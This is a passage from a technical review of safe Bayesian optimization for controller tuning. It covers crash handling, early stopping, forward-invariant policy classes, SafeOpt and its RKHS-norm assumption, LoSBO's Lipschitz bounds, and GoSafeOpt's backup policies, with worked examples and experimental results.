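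The last column uses a pessimistic virtual data point, which is an invented result that is bad but not far from what the model already expects. Von Rohr and colleagues calculate it as

virtual cost = max(μ(crashed setting), μ(current setting)) + 3·σ(crashed setting),

where the prediction μ and the uncertainty σ come from a model fitted only to the successful trials. Here μ is 1 and σ is 0.74, which gives 3.2. The false dip almost disappears, and the prediction still rises towards the crash. The factor of 3 is a choice that worked well in their tests. The algorithm recalculates the virtual costs as new results come in. According to the review by Stenger and colleagues, engineers can add virtual points to searches with several objectives without changing the formula that picks the next trial.

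Another option is to predict crashes with a classifier, a second model that estimates each untried setting's probability of success. The algorithm then multiplies the setting's expected improvement by this probability. Suppose setting A has an expected improvement of 4 and a 30% chance of success, while setting B has an expected improvement of 1.5 and a 95% chance. A scores 1.2 and B scores about 1.4, so the algorithm runs B. If A's expected improvement were 10, it would score 3, and the algorithm would run it despite the 70% chance of a crash. To cap the risk, an engineer has to exclude every setting below some minimum probability of success. The classifier also has its own parameters to tune. Marco and colleagues avoid the second model by combining crash labels and measured values in a single Gaussian process.

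### Crash reports from people

Preferential Bayesian optimization learns from people's judgments of which of two trials looked better, so it can be used when nobody can write down a formula for the objective. Menn and colleagues added a button for reporting crashes. After each report, the algorithm adds virtual comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one. With 10 successes and 3 crashes, this adds 30 comparisons, which push the search away from the settings that crashed.

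They tested this on artificial functions where about half of all settings counted as crashes. When the person compared each new trial with the best one so far, crash reports cut the average number of crashes per trial from 0.30 to 0.11. When the person compared two new trials each time, crash reports cut it only from 0.18 to 0.12. Final performance improved slightly in both cases.

The evidence from hardware is more limited. In one experiment, a rotating arm had to swing a pendulum upright. With crash reports, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed, compared with 8 without them and 9 with random settings. With a small weight attached to the pendulum, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 trials, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The method needs at least one successful trial in the first comparison, and it does not guarantee safety. In the backflip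 experiment, each of the three people tuning the drone still crashed it two or three times in 15 trials.

### Stopping a trial early

Many bad policies are recognizably bad within seconds, and letting them continue wastes time. In *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, Stenger, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule for costs that add up over a trial and never decrease, such as energy use or squared error. The machine stops as soon as the accumulated cost reaches the total for the best trial so far, because the policy can no longer improve on that trial.

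A stopped trial has no final cost, and entering its partial cost as the total would make the policy look better than it is. The study compares three solutions. The first treats the stopped trial as a crash and uses a virtual data point. The second replaces the cost with the time a policy lasts before it reaches the best total cost, so a longer time is better. The third keeps the measured part of the cost and estimates the rest from trials that ran longer.

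The third solution performed most consistently in simulation, so the researchers tested it on a real three-tank system, in which a controller with two gains regulated the water level. The solution reached a benchmark level of performance in 22 minutes, 35% less than the 34 minutes needed with full-length trials. In the simulations, the time saving was 48%.

This rule keeps the trials on schedule but doesn't protect the machine. In the one-gain system, a gain of 1.1 has a lower state cost than any safe gain, so the rule would let its trial run to the end even though the first action breaks the limit. A safety stop has to monitor the safety margin itself and act before the margin reaches zero, because machines need time to stop.

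The rule also needs to change when there are several objectives, because a trial that has already used more energy than the most efficient one so far may still be the fastest. The engineer can stop a trial without losing a Pareto-optimal policy only when a single completed policy has lower totals on every objective than the trial has accumulated so far.

### Searching near a policy that works

A local search starts from a policy that works and changes it in small steps, so most of its trials are unlikely to be much worse than the last good one. Some versions search only within a small region around the best policy found so far, enlarging the region after successes and shrinking it after failures.

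The algorithm of von Rohr and colleagues follows the slope of the cost instead. To tune two gains, it first runs three trials near the current setting, chosen to estimate the slope with as little uncertainty as possible. It then moves the gains in the direction that lowers the cost and runs a fourth trial to check the new setting. If that trial crashes, the algorithm returns to a setting that has already worked. It also adds virtual data points for earlier crashes, so that the estimated slope leads away from the crash region.

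They tested the algorithm on a system of three water tanks, where a trial counted as a crash if the water in any tank rose too high. With a limit of 7.5 litres, it ran 33 trials in about an hour and a half without a crash, and performance improved by about 33%. Most settings were safe at this limit anyway. With a limit of 6.1 litres, many settings triggered the emergency stop, and three of the algorithm's trials crashed, two of them while it was estimating the slope. The algorithm still found a similarly good controller. In a third experiment, with five parameters and a deliberately poor start, performance improved by about 50% in 54 trials without a crash.

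Local search's main weakness is that it can settle on a policy that beats its neighbours but is far from the best. Von Rohr and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that controller tuning often has only one minimum, which would reduce this problem. If there are several minima, the engineer can repeat the search from different starting policies, but each of these must also be safe. Local search can also be slow if it starts far from a good setting. On the simplest simulated tank problems, random sampling found good gains sooner.

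### Preparing for the first trial

Before any tuning, the engineer should write each limit as a margin that sensors can measure in every trial. For the water tanks, the margin could be 6.1 litres minus the highest level during the trial. If the algorithm recorded only crashes, trials with margins of 0.1 litres and 2 litres would both count as successes, even though the smaller margin is a warning. If a formula can show that certain gains are unstable, the engineer can rule them out without a trial. Some limits are hard to measure, such as how rough a motion may look, so a person has to watch for violations.

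The next step is to find a starting policy, often the controller already in use or one calculated from a simplified model, and check that it is safe. A single good trial isn't enough. In the pendulum study, one of the initial settings failed in one run and succeeded in another, which Menn and colleagues attributed to noise and different starting positions. A policy that fails one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row. The engineer should therefore repeat the starting policy under the most demanding conditions planned for the tuning and measure how much the margin varies between repeats. If it varies by 0.3 litres and the smallest margin so far is 0.1 litres, the policy is too close to the limit to be a good starting point.

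The engineer can then narrow the search range. Crashes in the backflip experiment occurred near the edges of the range, as did the trials that users rejected when they steered a small balancing robot around cones. Starting with a smaller range and widening it later would avoid some of these trials, although the best setting may lie outside the initial range.

Stability formulas can help to set the range, but they may permit far too much. For their robot joint, Mishra and colleagues derive a limit on the integral gain Kᵢ:

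Kᵢ < (1 + K·Kₚ) / (K·Δt),

where Kₚ is the proportional gain, K is the strength of the joint's response and Δt is the time between control updates. With K = 1, Kₚ = 3 and an update every 0.01 seconds, the formula allows integral gains up to 400. But it assumes that there is no delay. With a delay of three updates, which their robustness tests include, a gain just below 400 makes the joint unstable. This is one reason to add a second check, as they do with a short simulation.

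### Using simulation without trusting it fully

Simulation can rule out many more policies, as long as real trials can correct it. An early example is *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), in which a robot arm hits an ice-hockey puck towards a target. The puck had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table. The researchers didn't know the friction between the puck and the table, so they simulated a range of values. They scored each policy's safety by its smallest margin under any of the simulated conditions, and kept the policy with the best score for each region of the table.

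On the real robot, a Gaussian process started from these simulated scores and corrected them after every trial. The robot could run a policy only if μ − κ·σ was at least the required margin, where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the policy's safety margin and κ sets the level of caution. Among the policies that met this condition, the algorithm chose the one with the largest expected improvement.

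The researchers repeated the real experiment eight times, with 15 trials each time. With their method, the robot never broke the limit. It broke the limit an average of 4.4 times per experiment when they used the simulated safety scores without correcting them, and 3.0 times when they corrected the scores but prepared the policies for a single friction value. Both the varied simulations and the corrections therefore seem to matter. In a simulated version of the hockey task, with 20 trials per experiment, uncorrected scores led to almost 16 violations each.

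In another simulated task, where an arm had to avoid forbidden regions, the full method averaged 0.33 violations per experiment. Even if the Gaussian process is accurate, the safety check with κ = 2 allows a risk of up to about 2.3% per trial, which could add up to a 29% chance of at least one violation over 15 independent trials. With κ = 3, the limit over 15 trials is about 2%, but the robot has fewer policies to choose from.

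### Policy classes in which every member is safe

The strictest preparation is to restrict the search to policies that all keep the machine within its limits. The learning algorithm can then select any of them, even at random, because none is unsafe. To build such a class of policies, the engineer needs a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that lies within the limits and that the machine never leaves once it is inside. From every state in this set, every policy in the class must lead to a next state that is also in the set.

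In the one-gain system, for example, if the state is between −1 and 1, any gain from 0.2 to 1.0 keeps the next state in that range with an action of at most 1. An algorithm could therefore safely switch among these gains at every step.

For machines with many state variables, engineers often describe the set with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and grows with the error. The set contains all states where V is at most some level ρ. If V decreases everywhere on the boundary, a state that starts inside can't leave the set.

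Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, apply this approach to a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover there. At each decision, their learning algorithm picks one vector of 14 gains from a finite table, and a conventional controller uses those gains to command the motors. The researchers computed the table in advance so that every entry, used on its own, makes tracking errors die out.

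The proof starts from a controller that uses a model of the drone to cancel its nonlinear behaviour. The remaining error z then follows linear equations, and the planned path disturbs it. For any fixed entry in the table, the rate of change of V is at most

−α·‖z‖² + β·r²,

where α and β are positive constants and r is the largest value of the path's fourth time derivative, which is small for a smooth path. So V decreases whenever the squared error is larger than β·r²/α, and large errors shrink.

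The engineer has to choose ρ large enough to make this an invariant set. If V is at most λ times the squared error, the squared error on the boundary is at least ρ/λ, so V decreases there if ρ is greater than λ·β·r²/α. Tsai and colleagues omit the factor λ from this condition, but their version is sufficient only if λ is at most 1. The engineer also has to check that the set fits within the real limits on tilt, speed and position, since an invariant set can be too large to be useful.

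A more serious gap appears when the algorithm switches between entries. Each gain vector has its own function V and therefore its own invariant set, so a state inside one set may be outside another. Switching between two stable policies can even make the system unstable. Suppose the error has two parts, (a, b). Policy 1 turns it into (2b, 0), and policy 2 turns it into (0, 2a). Either policy alone removes any error within two steps. But if the algorithm alternates between them, starting with policy 2, the error goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), and keeps doubling.

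One remedy is to hold each policy for a minimum time. In this example, using each policy for at least two steps always removes the error, but the error may double first, which could already break a limit. Tsai and colleagues impose a holding time, but their proof gives no minimum length. Their random policy also switched gains 987 times on average in flights of 1,000 time steps, which leaves almost no holding time if each change counts once. A stronger remedy is to find a single function V that decreases for every entry in the table. If the table is finite, there are finitely many conditions to check, and the guarantee then covers any sequence of choices.

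The researchers compared four ways of choosing from the table in simulation: the learned policy, two versions that sometimes chose at random, and one that always chose at random. Each flew 40 test flights, or rollouts, of 10 seconds. None of the 160 flights broke a limit on attitude, position or speed. The largest pitch angle was about 18 degrees for the learned policy and 19 degrees for the fully random one, so the flights were similarly safe however the entries were chosen.

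These results depend on conditions that a real drone may not meet. The controller needs an accurate model to cancel the nonlinear behaviour, and the simulation kept the drone's mass and inertia fixed. The proof covers disturbances from the planned path, but not wind, sensor noise or motors that reach their maximum thrust. Even in simulation, 40 flights per policy without a violation can't rule out a low violation rate.

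### What a restricted class gives up

Every policy in a restricted class has to be safe everywhere in the set, even in the worst case, so the class excludes policies that would be safe most of the time. For example, it excludes a gain that is too aggressive far from the target, even though that gain may be ideal close to it. Preparing for larger disturbances shrinks the class further. In the one-gain system, disturbances of up to 0.3 per step would raise the lowest permitted gain from 0.2 to 0.5 and exclude the policies that use the least action.

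Requiring a single V for the whole table can have the same effect, because the engineer may have to delete good gain vectors until such a function exists. A finite table also has gaps between its entries. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their collection of policies and suggest then fine-tuning the best policy with a safe optimization method.

Tsai and colleagues didn't test a policy without their restriction, so their results don't show how much better a drone could fly if the algorithm were free to choose any gains. Within the restriction, the learned policy had an average reward of −1,873, compared with −2,353 for random choices from the same table, so learning reduced the total penalty by about 20%. Part of this reduction came from switching less often, since the reward includes a penalty for each switch.

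An engineer can estimate how much performance is lost by restricting the policy class by tuning the same machine in simulation, where unsafe trials do no harm, with and without the restriction and comparing the two safe Pareto fronts. If the two fronts are close, the restricted class is a good choice. If the restriction rules out much better policies, the engineer can use a wider class and control the risk in other ways, such as choosing each trial more carefully or adding a safety filter that corrects dangerous actions.

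## Choosing the next policy from those believed safe

For many machines, nobody can construct a useful class of policies that are all safe, so the tuning algorithm has to decide before each trial which untried policies the machine may run. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and others published in 2015, starts from a safe policy and gradually enlarges the set of policies it predicts are safe. Its safety guarantee depends on a number that engineers can rarely supply. Some newer algorithms don't require that number, but they require other knowledge instead.

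### How SafeOpt works

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to tune a controller with SafeOpt. They defined safety by performance alone. The later version of SafeOpt models each constraint separately, and it kept their quadrotor within its angular velocity limit.

The machine first runs the starting policy. The algorithm then fits one Gaussian process to the measured cost and another to each safety margin. Its safety check is the one from the ice-hockey experiment, with β in place of κ. An untried setting enters the safe set only if its predicted margin μ and uncertainty σ satisfy

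μ − β·σ ≥ 0

for every constraint. A setting with a predicted margin of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 passes with β = 1, because 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. It fails with β = 2, because 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Most admitted settings aren't worth a trial. A setting is a possible optimiser if its cost could still be lower than the lowest cost the algorithm can already guarantee. It is an expander if a good result there would admit at least one new setting. To find the expanders, the algorithm adds an imaginary trial at a setting, with the most favourable plausible margin, μ + β·σ, and checks whether any excluded setting would then pass.

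The table shows four neighbouring settings with β = 2. The values are invented.

| Setting | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Lowest plausible margin | Plausible costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.8 to 5.2 | safe, but not worth another trial |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3.8 to 4.6 | possible optimiser |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 4.0 to 5.6 | possible optimiser and expander |
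| 4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.1 | 2.5 to 4.5 | not admitted |

Setting 1 can't be the best, because its cost is at least 4.8 and setting 2's is at most 4.6. Setting 3 might have a cost of only 4.0, and a good safety margin there would also be evidence that setting 4 is safe. Among the possible optimisers and expanders, SafeOpt runs the setting with the widest range of plausible values, which is setting 3, whose cost is uncertain by 1.6. Setting 4 seems to have the lowest cost, but the machine can't run it until it is believed safe.

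Suppose the trial of setting 3 has a margin of 0.45. The updated model might then predict a margin of 0.35 for setting 4, with an uncertainty of 0.12. The lowest plausible margin for setting 4 rises to 0.11, so the algorithm admits it. The cycle continues until all the remaining ranges are narrower than a chosen tolerance. SafeOpt then recommends the admitted setting with the lowest guaranteed cost.

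Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so sampling them expands the set efficiently. However, this also places many trials where the safety margin is smallest, and these will be the first to break a limit if the predicted bounds are slightly too optimistic.

### How far a single trial can extend the safe set

How cautious the method is depends on the Gaussian process as well as on β. For example, in the system with one adjustable gain k, the first action has size k and must not exceed 1, so the true margin on the action is 1 − k for all stable gains.

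Suppose the machine has run only k = 0.5 and measured a margin of 0.5 without noise. Before that trial, the model predicted a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every gain. It assumes that the correlation between two gains a distance d apart is

c = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. A long length scale means that the result of one trial says a lot about distant settings. After the trial, the model predicts a margin of 0.5·c with an uncertainty of √(1 − c²).

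With a length scale of ℓ = 1, SafeOpt now admits gains up to 0.97 if β = 1, 0.75 if β = 2 and 0.67 if β = 3. All of these are safe. But if the engineer assumes ℓ = 4 and keeps β = 2, SafeOpt admits gains up to 1.48, and the machine could run a policy whose first action exceeds the limit by almost half.

Software for Bayesian optimization often re-estimates the length scale from the data during the search. In a safe search, re-estimating can enlarge the safe set without any new evidence about the margin at its edge. The usual safety proofs don't cover this case because they assume a fixed length scale.

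### Expanding first and optimizing later

SafeOpt compares uncertainties about costs with uncertainties about margins, even though costs and margins may have different units. If a cost in watts varies by hundreds and a margin in metres varies by tenths, uncertainty about the cost will nearly always determine the next trial. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but they have to choose the scales before they know the functions.

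*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes StageOpt, which avoids this comparison between costs and margins by splitting the search into two stages. In the expansion stage, it runs only expanders, always choosing the one with the most uncertain margin. Once the uncertainty in these margins falls within a tolerance, it switches to ordinary Bayesian optimization and looks for the best setting inside the safe set. The engineer doesn't need to measure the objective during the expansion stage. In a medical trial, for example, doctors could begin by asking only whether a treatment is comfortable.

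Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 random combinations of objectives and constraints, with ten starting points for each and 100 trials per search. They made the safety functions vary a tenth as much as the objective, a case that should favour StageOpt. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

They also used StageOpt to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of a patient with tetraplegia, who tried to grip in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had found. The physicians didn't judge the expansion complete until 300 to 400 trials had been run. An engineer with 50 trials can't run an expansion that long, and complete expansion also uses trials on safe regions where performance is poor.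 In the simulations, the researchers therefore ended the expansion when the safe set hadn't grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest.

### What the guarantee requires

With β = 2, the risk for a single prediction is about 2.3%, as in the ice-hockey experiment, but SafeOpt's guarantee covers much more than one prediction. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ, the bounds have to contain the true function at every setting and after every trial. A value of β that achieves this is

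β = B + R·√(2·(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R measures the strength of the noise, γ is the most information that the trials so far could have given about the function, and B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (its RKHS norm).

The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the Gaussian process's correlation formula, and both large values and abrupt changes raise it. The formula defines a smooth bump of a certain width, and in the theory the true function is a sum of such bumps, some positive and some negative. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between two settings a fifth of a length scale apart has a norm of at least 10, because such a steep drop requires large bumps that nearly cancel.

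Since β is never smaller than B, a function with a norm of 10 needs a β of at least 10. With an uncertainty of 0.2, a setting would then need a predicted margin of at least 2, compared with 0.4 if β were 2.

Engineers rarely know the value of B. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Even exact function values generally give only lower bounds, and measurements from a machine are noisy.

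The norm also depends on how the machine behaves at settings it must never run. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that abrupt changes are most likely in unsafe regions. A policy that multiplies a deviation by 0.9999 at each step is stable, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 is not, so a tiny change in a parameter can cause a huge change in the result. To choose a valid B for the whole search range, an engineer would need to know how badly the machine behaves when it is unstable.

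Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt that they knew of avoided the problem by setting β to a constant. The quadrotor study used β = 2, and others used 3 or 4. These values have worked in experiments, but the safety guarantee no longer holds with them. Engineers can't tune β by trial and error, because the errors would be the safety violations that the method is meant to prevent.

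### How often the usual values fail

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They set a safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. The versions of SafeOpt with a specified norm calculated β with a sharper form of the formula above and δ = 0.01. All versions received a correct bound on the function's slope.

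| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

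A final performance of 100% means the algorithm found the function's best value, and 0% means its result was exactly at the safety threshold. LoSBO is the researchers' own algorithm.

With β = 2, about one run in 25 broke the limit on average, but on the worst function more than one in four did. With the norm set to 2.5, a quarter of the true value, the average was 0.86%, which is below δ = 0.01. But the guarantee should hold for each function, and on the worst one the algorithm failed 13 times as often as δ allows. The correct norm prevented all violations but made the algorithm so cautious that 30% of the runs never started. With twice the correct norm, 68% never started, so an engineer who doesn't know the norm can't solve this by guessing high.

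The researchers also tested the bounds separately. For each of 100 functions, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy data points and checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. According to the description, the data covered only a quarter of the range they checked. Many of the failures may therefore have occurred far from any data, where SafeOpt wouldn't run a trial.

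Even with a correct norm, SafeOpt can break the safety limit if the assumed length scale is wrong. When the length scale was four times too long, it broke the limit in 12.57% of runs. The paper also reports a rate of 9.43% for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, so only the rough size of the effect is reliable.

These percentages don't apply directly to a real machine, because they come from random functions and the margin of a well-designed controller may vary much more smoothly. The successful experiments with β = 2 are also weak evidence. If 3.95% of tuning runs ended in a violation, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in ten runs. It is therefore reasonable to treat a fixed β as a caution setting with an unknown failure rate.

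### LoSBO: safety from a bound on the slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing trials but doesn't use it to judge safety. Instead, the engineer supplies two bounds. E is the largest possible measurement error. L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the parameters, known as a Lipschitz constant. After a trial, the algorithm admits every setting at a distance d for which

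measured margin − E − L·d ≥ 0.

The true margin at the tested setting is at least the measured margin minus E, and the margin can fall by at most L·d over a distance d. If both bounds are correct, the margin is therefore certain to be zero or positive at every admitted setting. β and the length scale then affect only how quickly the search finds a good policy.

In the one-gain system, suppose LoSBO starts at k = 0.5 with E = 0.05 and L = 2, and every reading equals the true margin. The first reading is 0.5, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.45. If the margin falls at the maximum slope of 2, it reaches zero after the gain increases by another 0.225, so the algorithm admits gains up to 0.725. A trial there gives a reading of 0.275 and extends the range to 0.8375, and the next trial extends it to about 0.894. Each trial halves the remaining distance to 0.95, where the reading equals the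 noise bound and the expansion stops.

The true slope is 1, so L = 2 is twice as large as necessary. With L = 1, the algorithm would admit gains up to 0.95 after one trial. But with L = 0.5, it would immediately admit gains up to 0.5 + 0.45/0.5 = 1.4. The first action at k = 1.4 exceeds the limit by 40%, and the algorithm has no other check to stop the trial.

Engineers can catch some wrong bounds by comparing readings. If the bounds L and E are right, two readings differ by at most L·d + 2E. With L = 0.5, the reading at k = 0.8 should be at most 0.25 below the one at 0.5, but it is 0.3 below, so at least one of the bounds is wrong. This check only helps if the machine runs nearby settings before distant ones, so it makes sense to keep the first few steps small even when the formula allows larger ones. Passing the check doesn't prove that the slope bound is correct elsewhere.

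The example also has to stay within the stable gains, from 0.2 to 2.2. From k = 0.5 with L = 2, LoSBO also admits lower gains, down to 0.275. With the reading of 0.725 at k = 0.275, the same formula would admit every gain down to −0.06, including unstable ones. Just below k = 0.2, the deviation and the action grow without limit in a long trial, so the margin on the action drops abruptly and no finite slope bound is correct. The engineer has to exclude the unstable gains beforehand, for example with a stability formula.

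LoSBO performed best in the synthetic tests, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers calculated the slope from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. LoSBO has also not been proven to find the best reachable setting. The researchers suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they never observed this.

The main disagreement is whether the slope bound L is easier to supply than the RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and says that practitioners have to judge the assumptions case by case. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) objects that both L and the largest noise value are usually unknown, and that estimating L is itself delicate. Estimating it from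 trials would also be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

For the action limit, an engineer can get the slope from the controller's formula without running the machine, because the first action is the gain times the starting deviation. No such formula exists for a quadrotor's peak angular velocity, which depends on the whole flight. Even so, a slope has units that an engineer can discuss, such as metres of clearance per unit of gain, and measurements can show that it is wrong, so a mistake in L is easier to notice than a mistake in the norm.

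Baumann and colleagues made the same choice in their algorithm, CoLSafe. It estimates the margin from a weighted average of nearby trials, which takes much less computation than a Gaussian process when there are many trials. If L is known and extreme noise values are rare, CoLSafe guarantees safety with high probability. In a simulated robot-arm task, its safe set had stopped growing by the 60th trial, while SafeOpt's continued to grow.

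SafeOpt and LoSBO also have to check a grid of settings. With 50 values per parameter, three parameters give 125,000 settings, but six give more than 15 billion. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around tested settings, so LoS-GP-UCB can search inside each ball with an ordinary optimization method.

### Estimating the norm from data

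Other researchers keep SafeOpt's approach but try to estimate the RKHS norm during the search. After each trial, PACSBO, an early version, generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far and calculates their norms. It then requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus an allowance for having sampled only some of the possible functions. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over all such random functions.

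The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues uses a high value from the sample instead of the average. In their experiments, it generated 1,000 functions and chose a norm larger than those of about 92% of them, unless a neural network's estimate was higher. The functions differ widely after few trials and become more alike as data accumulate, so the norm estimate tends to become tighter.

In a test with 200 functions of known norm, the estimated norm was too low for two. On an example function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the limit when the researchers set the norm to 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when they set it to 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without breaking the limit. It also tuned two gains of a real rotating pendulum for 30 trials without a violation.

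With the values used in the experiments, the method guarantees only that the probability of staying safe throughout the search is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that no one has access to the true function's distribution, so this assumption amounts to prior knowledge about the function.

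If all trials so far lie in a smooth region and the margin drops sharply just outside it, the data are the same as they would be without the drop. Whether the random functions include such drops depends on how the researchers generate them, and the measurements can't be used to determine whether they should. The algorithm reduces the problem by estimating a separate norm for small regions around the tested settings. This lets it explore smooth regions faster, but every step outwards still relies on an assumption about the margin at untested settings.

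### Noise that doesn't fit the assumptions

The formula for β also assumes that very large measurement errors are extremely rare, which is not always true of radar and lidar sensors. It uses a single noise level R for all settings, which is wrong if aggressive gains make the readings noisier.

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025), Tokmak, Schön and Baumann proposed calculating the noise bound from samples. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many errors from a computer model of the noise and takes the largest as its bound, which requires no additional trials on the machine. If there is one function to learn, their settings require 71 draws for the first trial and 171 for the 200th.

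The researchers tested the method on a function whose noise increased with the parameter and had more extreme values than normally distributed noise. The method stayed within the safety limit, while the standard algorithm broke it. But the comparison favored the new method, because the researchers gave the standard algorithm a noise level of 0.00001 when the actual noise had a scale of one fifth of the parameter's value. In a more realistic simulation, the new method tuned two parameters of a robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, even though the best rewards lay close to the limit.

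The method still requires the RKHS norm, which is the main criticism of SafeOpt, and it also requires a noise model from which the engineer can draw samples. Its proof also has a gap. The sampled bound may fail with a probability of up to 10% in each trial, so some errors will probably exceed their bounds during a long search. Combining all the bounds to calculate β leaves some slack, but the proof treats the 10% as if it covered all trials together.

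### Safe regions that are separated

Suppose a robot arm is safe with a stiffness setting from 1 to 3 or from 5 to 8. Between 3 and 5, its controller excites a vibration that carries the arm past a position limit. If the starting policy has a stiffness of 2 and the best policy has a stiffness of 6, none of the algorithms described so far can be relied on to find the best one.

LoSBO never admits settings past the edge of an unsafe region, however many trials the machine runs, because the distance it admits around a tested setting is at most the true margin divided by L, and the margin can't become negative within that distance. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for SafeOpt, that if the best setting isn't reachable from the initial safe set, it never becomes reachable. A larger L or β only makes the steps smaller. If the engineer knows a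 safe policy in each region, the search can start from all of them.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) allows a trial to be interrupted, whereas SafeOpt assumes that each trial runs to its end. The algorithm monitors the machine's state during the trial, so it can try an unproven policy and switch to a known one, called a backup policy, before the machine reaches a limit.

For this to work, the algorithm has to know from which states a backup policy can still keep the machine safe. GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state, then also varies the starting state to learn which policies are safe from which states. It runs settings outside the safe set only after this, and switches to a backup policy if the machine reaches the edge of the states from which it knows how to recover. If a trial ends without a switch, the setting is safe, and the algorithm can explore the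 new region around it.

The order matters because, without the second stage, the algorithm would have identified so few recoverable states that it would have to interrupt most of the unproven trials. But that stage is also GoSafe's main limitation, since it needs a grid over states and parameters together. Even with only 20 values for each, a robot arm with six state variables and two parameters would need 20⁸ grid points, or about 26 billion.

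GoSafeOpt removes this second stage. If a policy has completed a safe trial, it was also safe from every state it passed through. A single trial therefore provides a backup policy for hundreds of recorded states. This holds only if the measured state includes everything that affects how the system will behave. An unmeasured change in motor temperature, for example, could make the same policy unsafe the next time.

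While an unproven policy is running, GoSafeOpt compares the current state with the recorded ones. It lets the trial continue only if some backup policy satisfies

guaranteed margin ≥ Lₓ·(distance to the recorded state + Ξ).

Here Lₓ limits how quickly the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. If a backup policy guarantees a margin of 0.2 metres, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.02 metres, the trial can continue while the state is within 0.08 metres of the recorded one. Beyond that distance, the algorithm has to switch unless another backup policy qualifies.

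In the arm example, a trial with a stiffness of 6 may stay close to states that earlier safe trials passed through. If so, it ends without switching to a backup policy, and GoSafeOpt has found the second safe region. With a stiffness of 4, the vibration carries the arm away from those states, and a backup policy with a stiffness of 2 takes over before the arm reaches its limit. The algorithm marks the stiffness of 4 as failed, but may try it again after learning more backup policies.

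This strategy works less well if the new policy has to pass through unfamiliar states. If every earlier trial moved the arm around the left side of a post, a policy that goes around the right side soon leaves the recorded states. GoSafeOpt then switches to a backup policy even if the new route would have been safe.

The method applies only to stepwise limits, because a backup policy can steer the arm away from an obstacle but can't restore energy that the trial has already used. Like SafeOpt, the proof assumes a known bound on the norm, and it also requires the engineer to supply Lₓ and Ξ. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Ξ from controlled experiments with the starting policy, but these may underestimate how fast a worse policy moves the machine.

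One test of GoSafeOpt used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, with 20 searches of 200 trials each. A grid search, possible only in simulation, showed two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on the starting policy. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid, well inside the tolerance of 0.1. In another task, where the arm had to follow a path, GoSafeOpt performed about as well as a constrained method that allowed violations during the search. That method averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per search, while GoSafeOpt had none.

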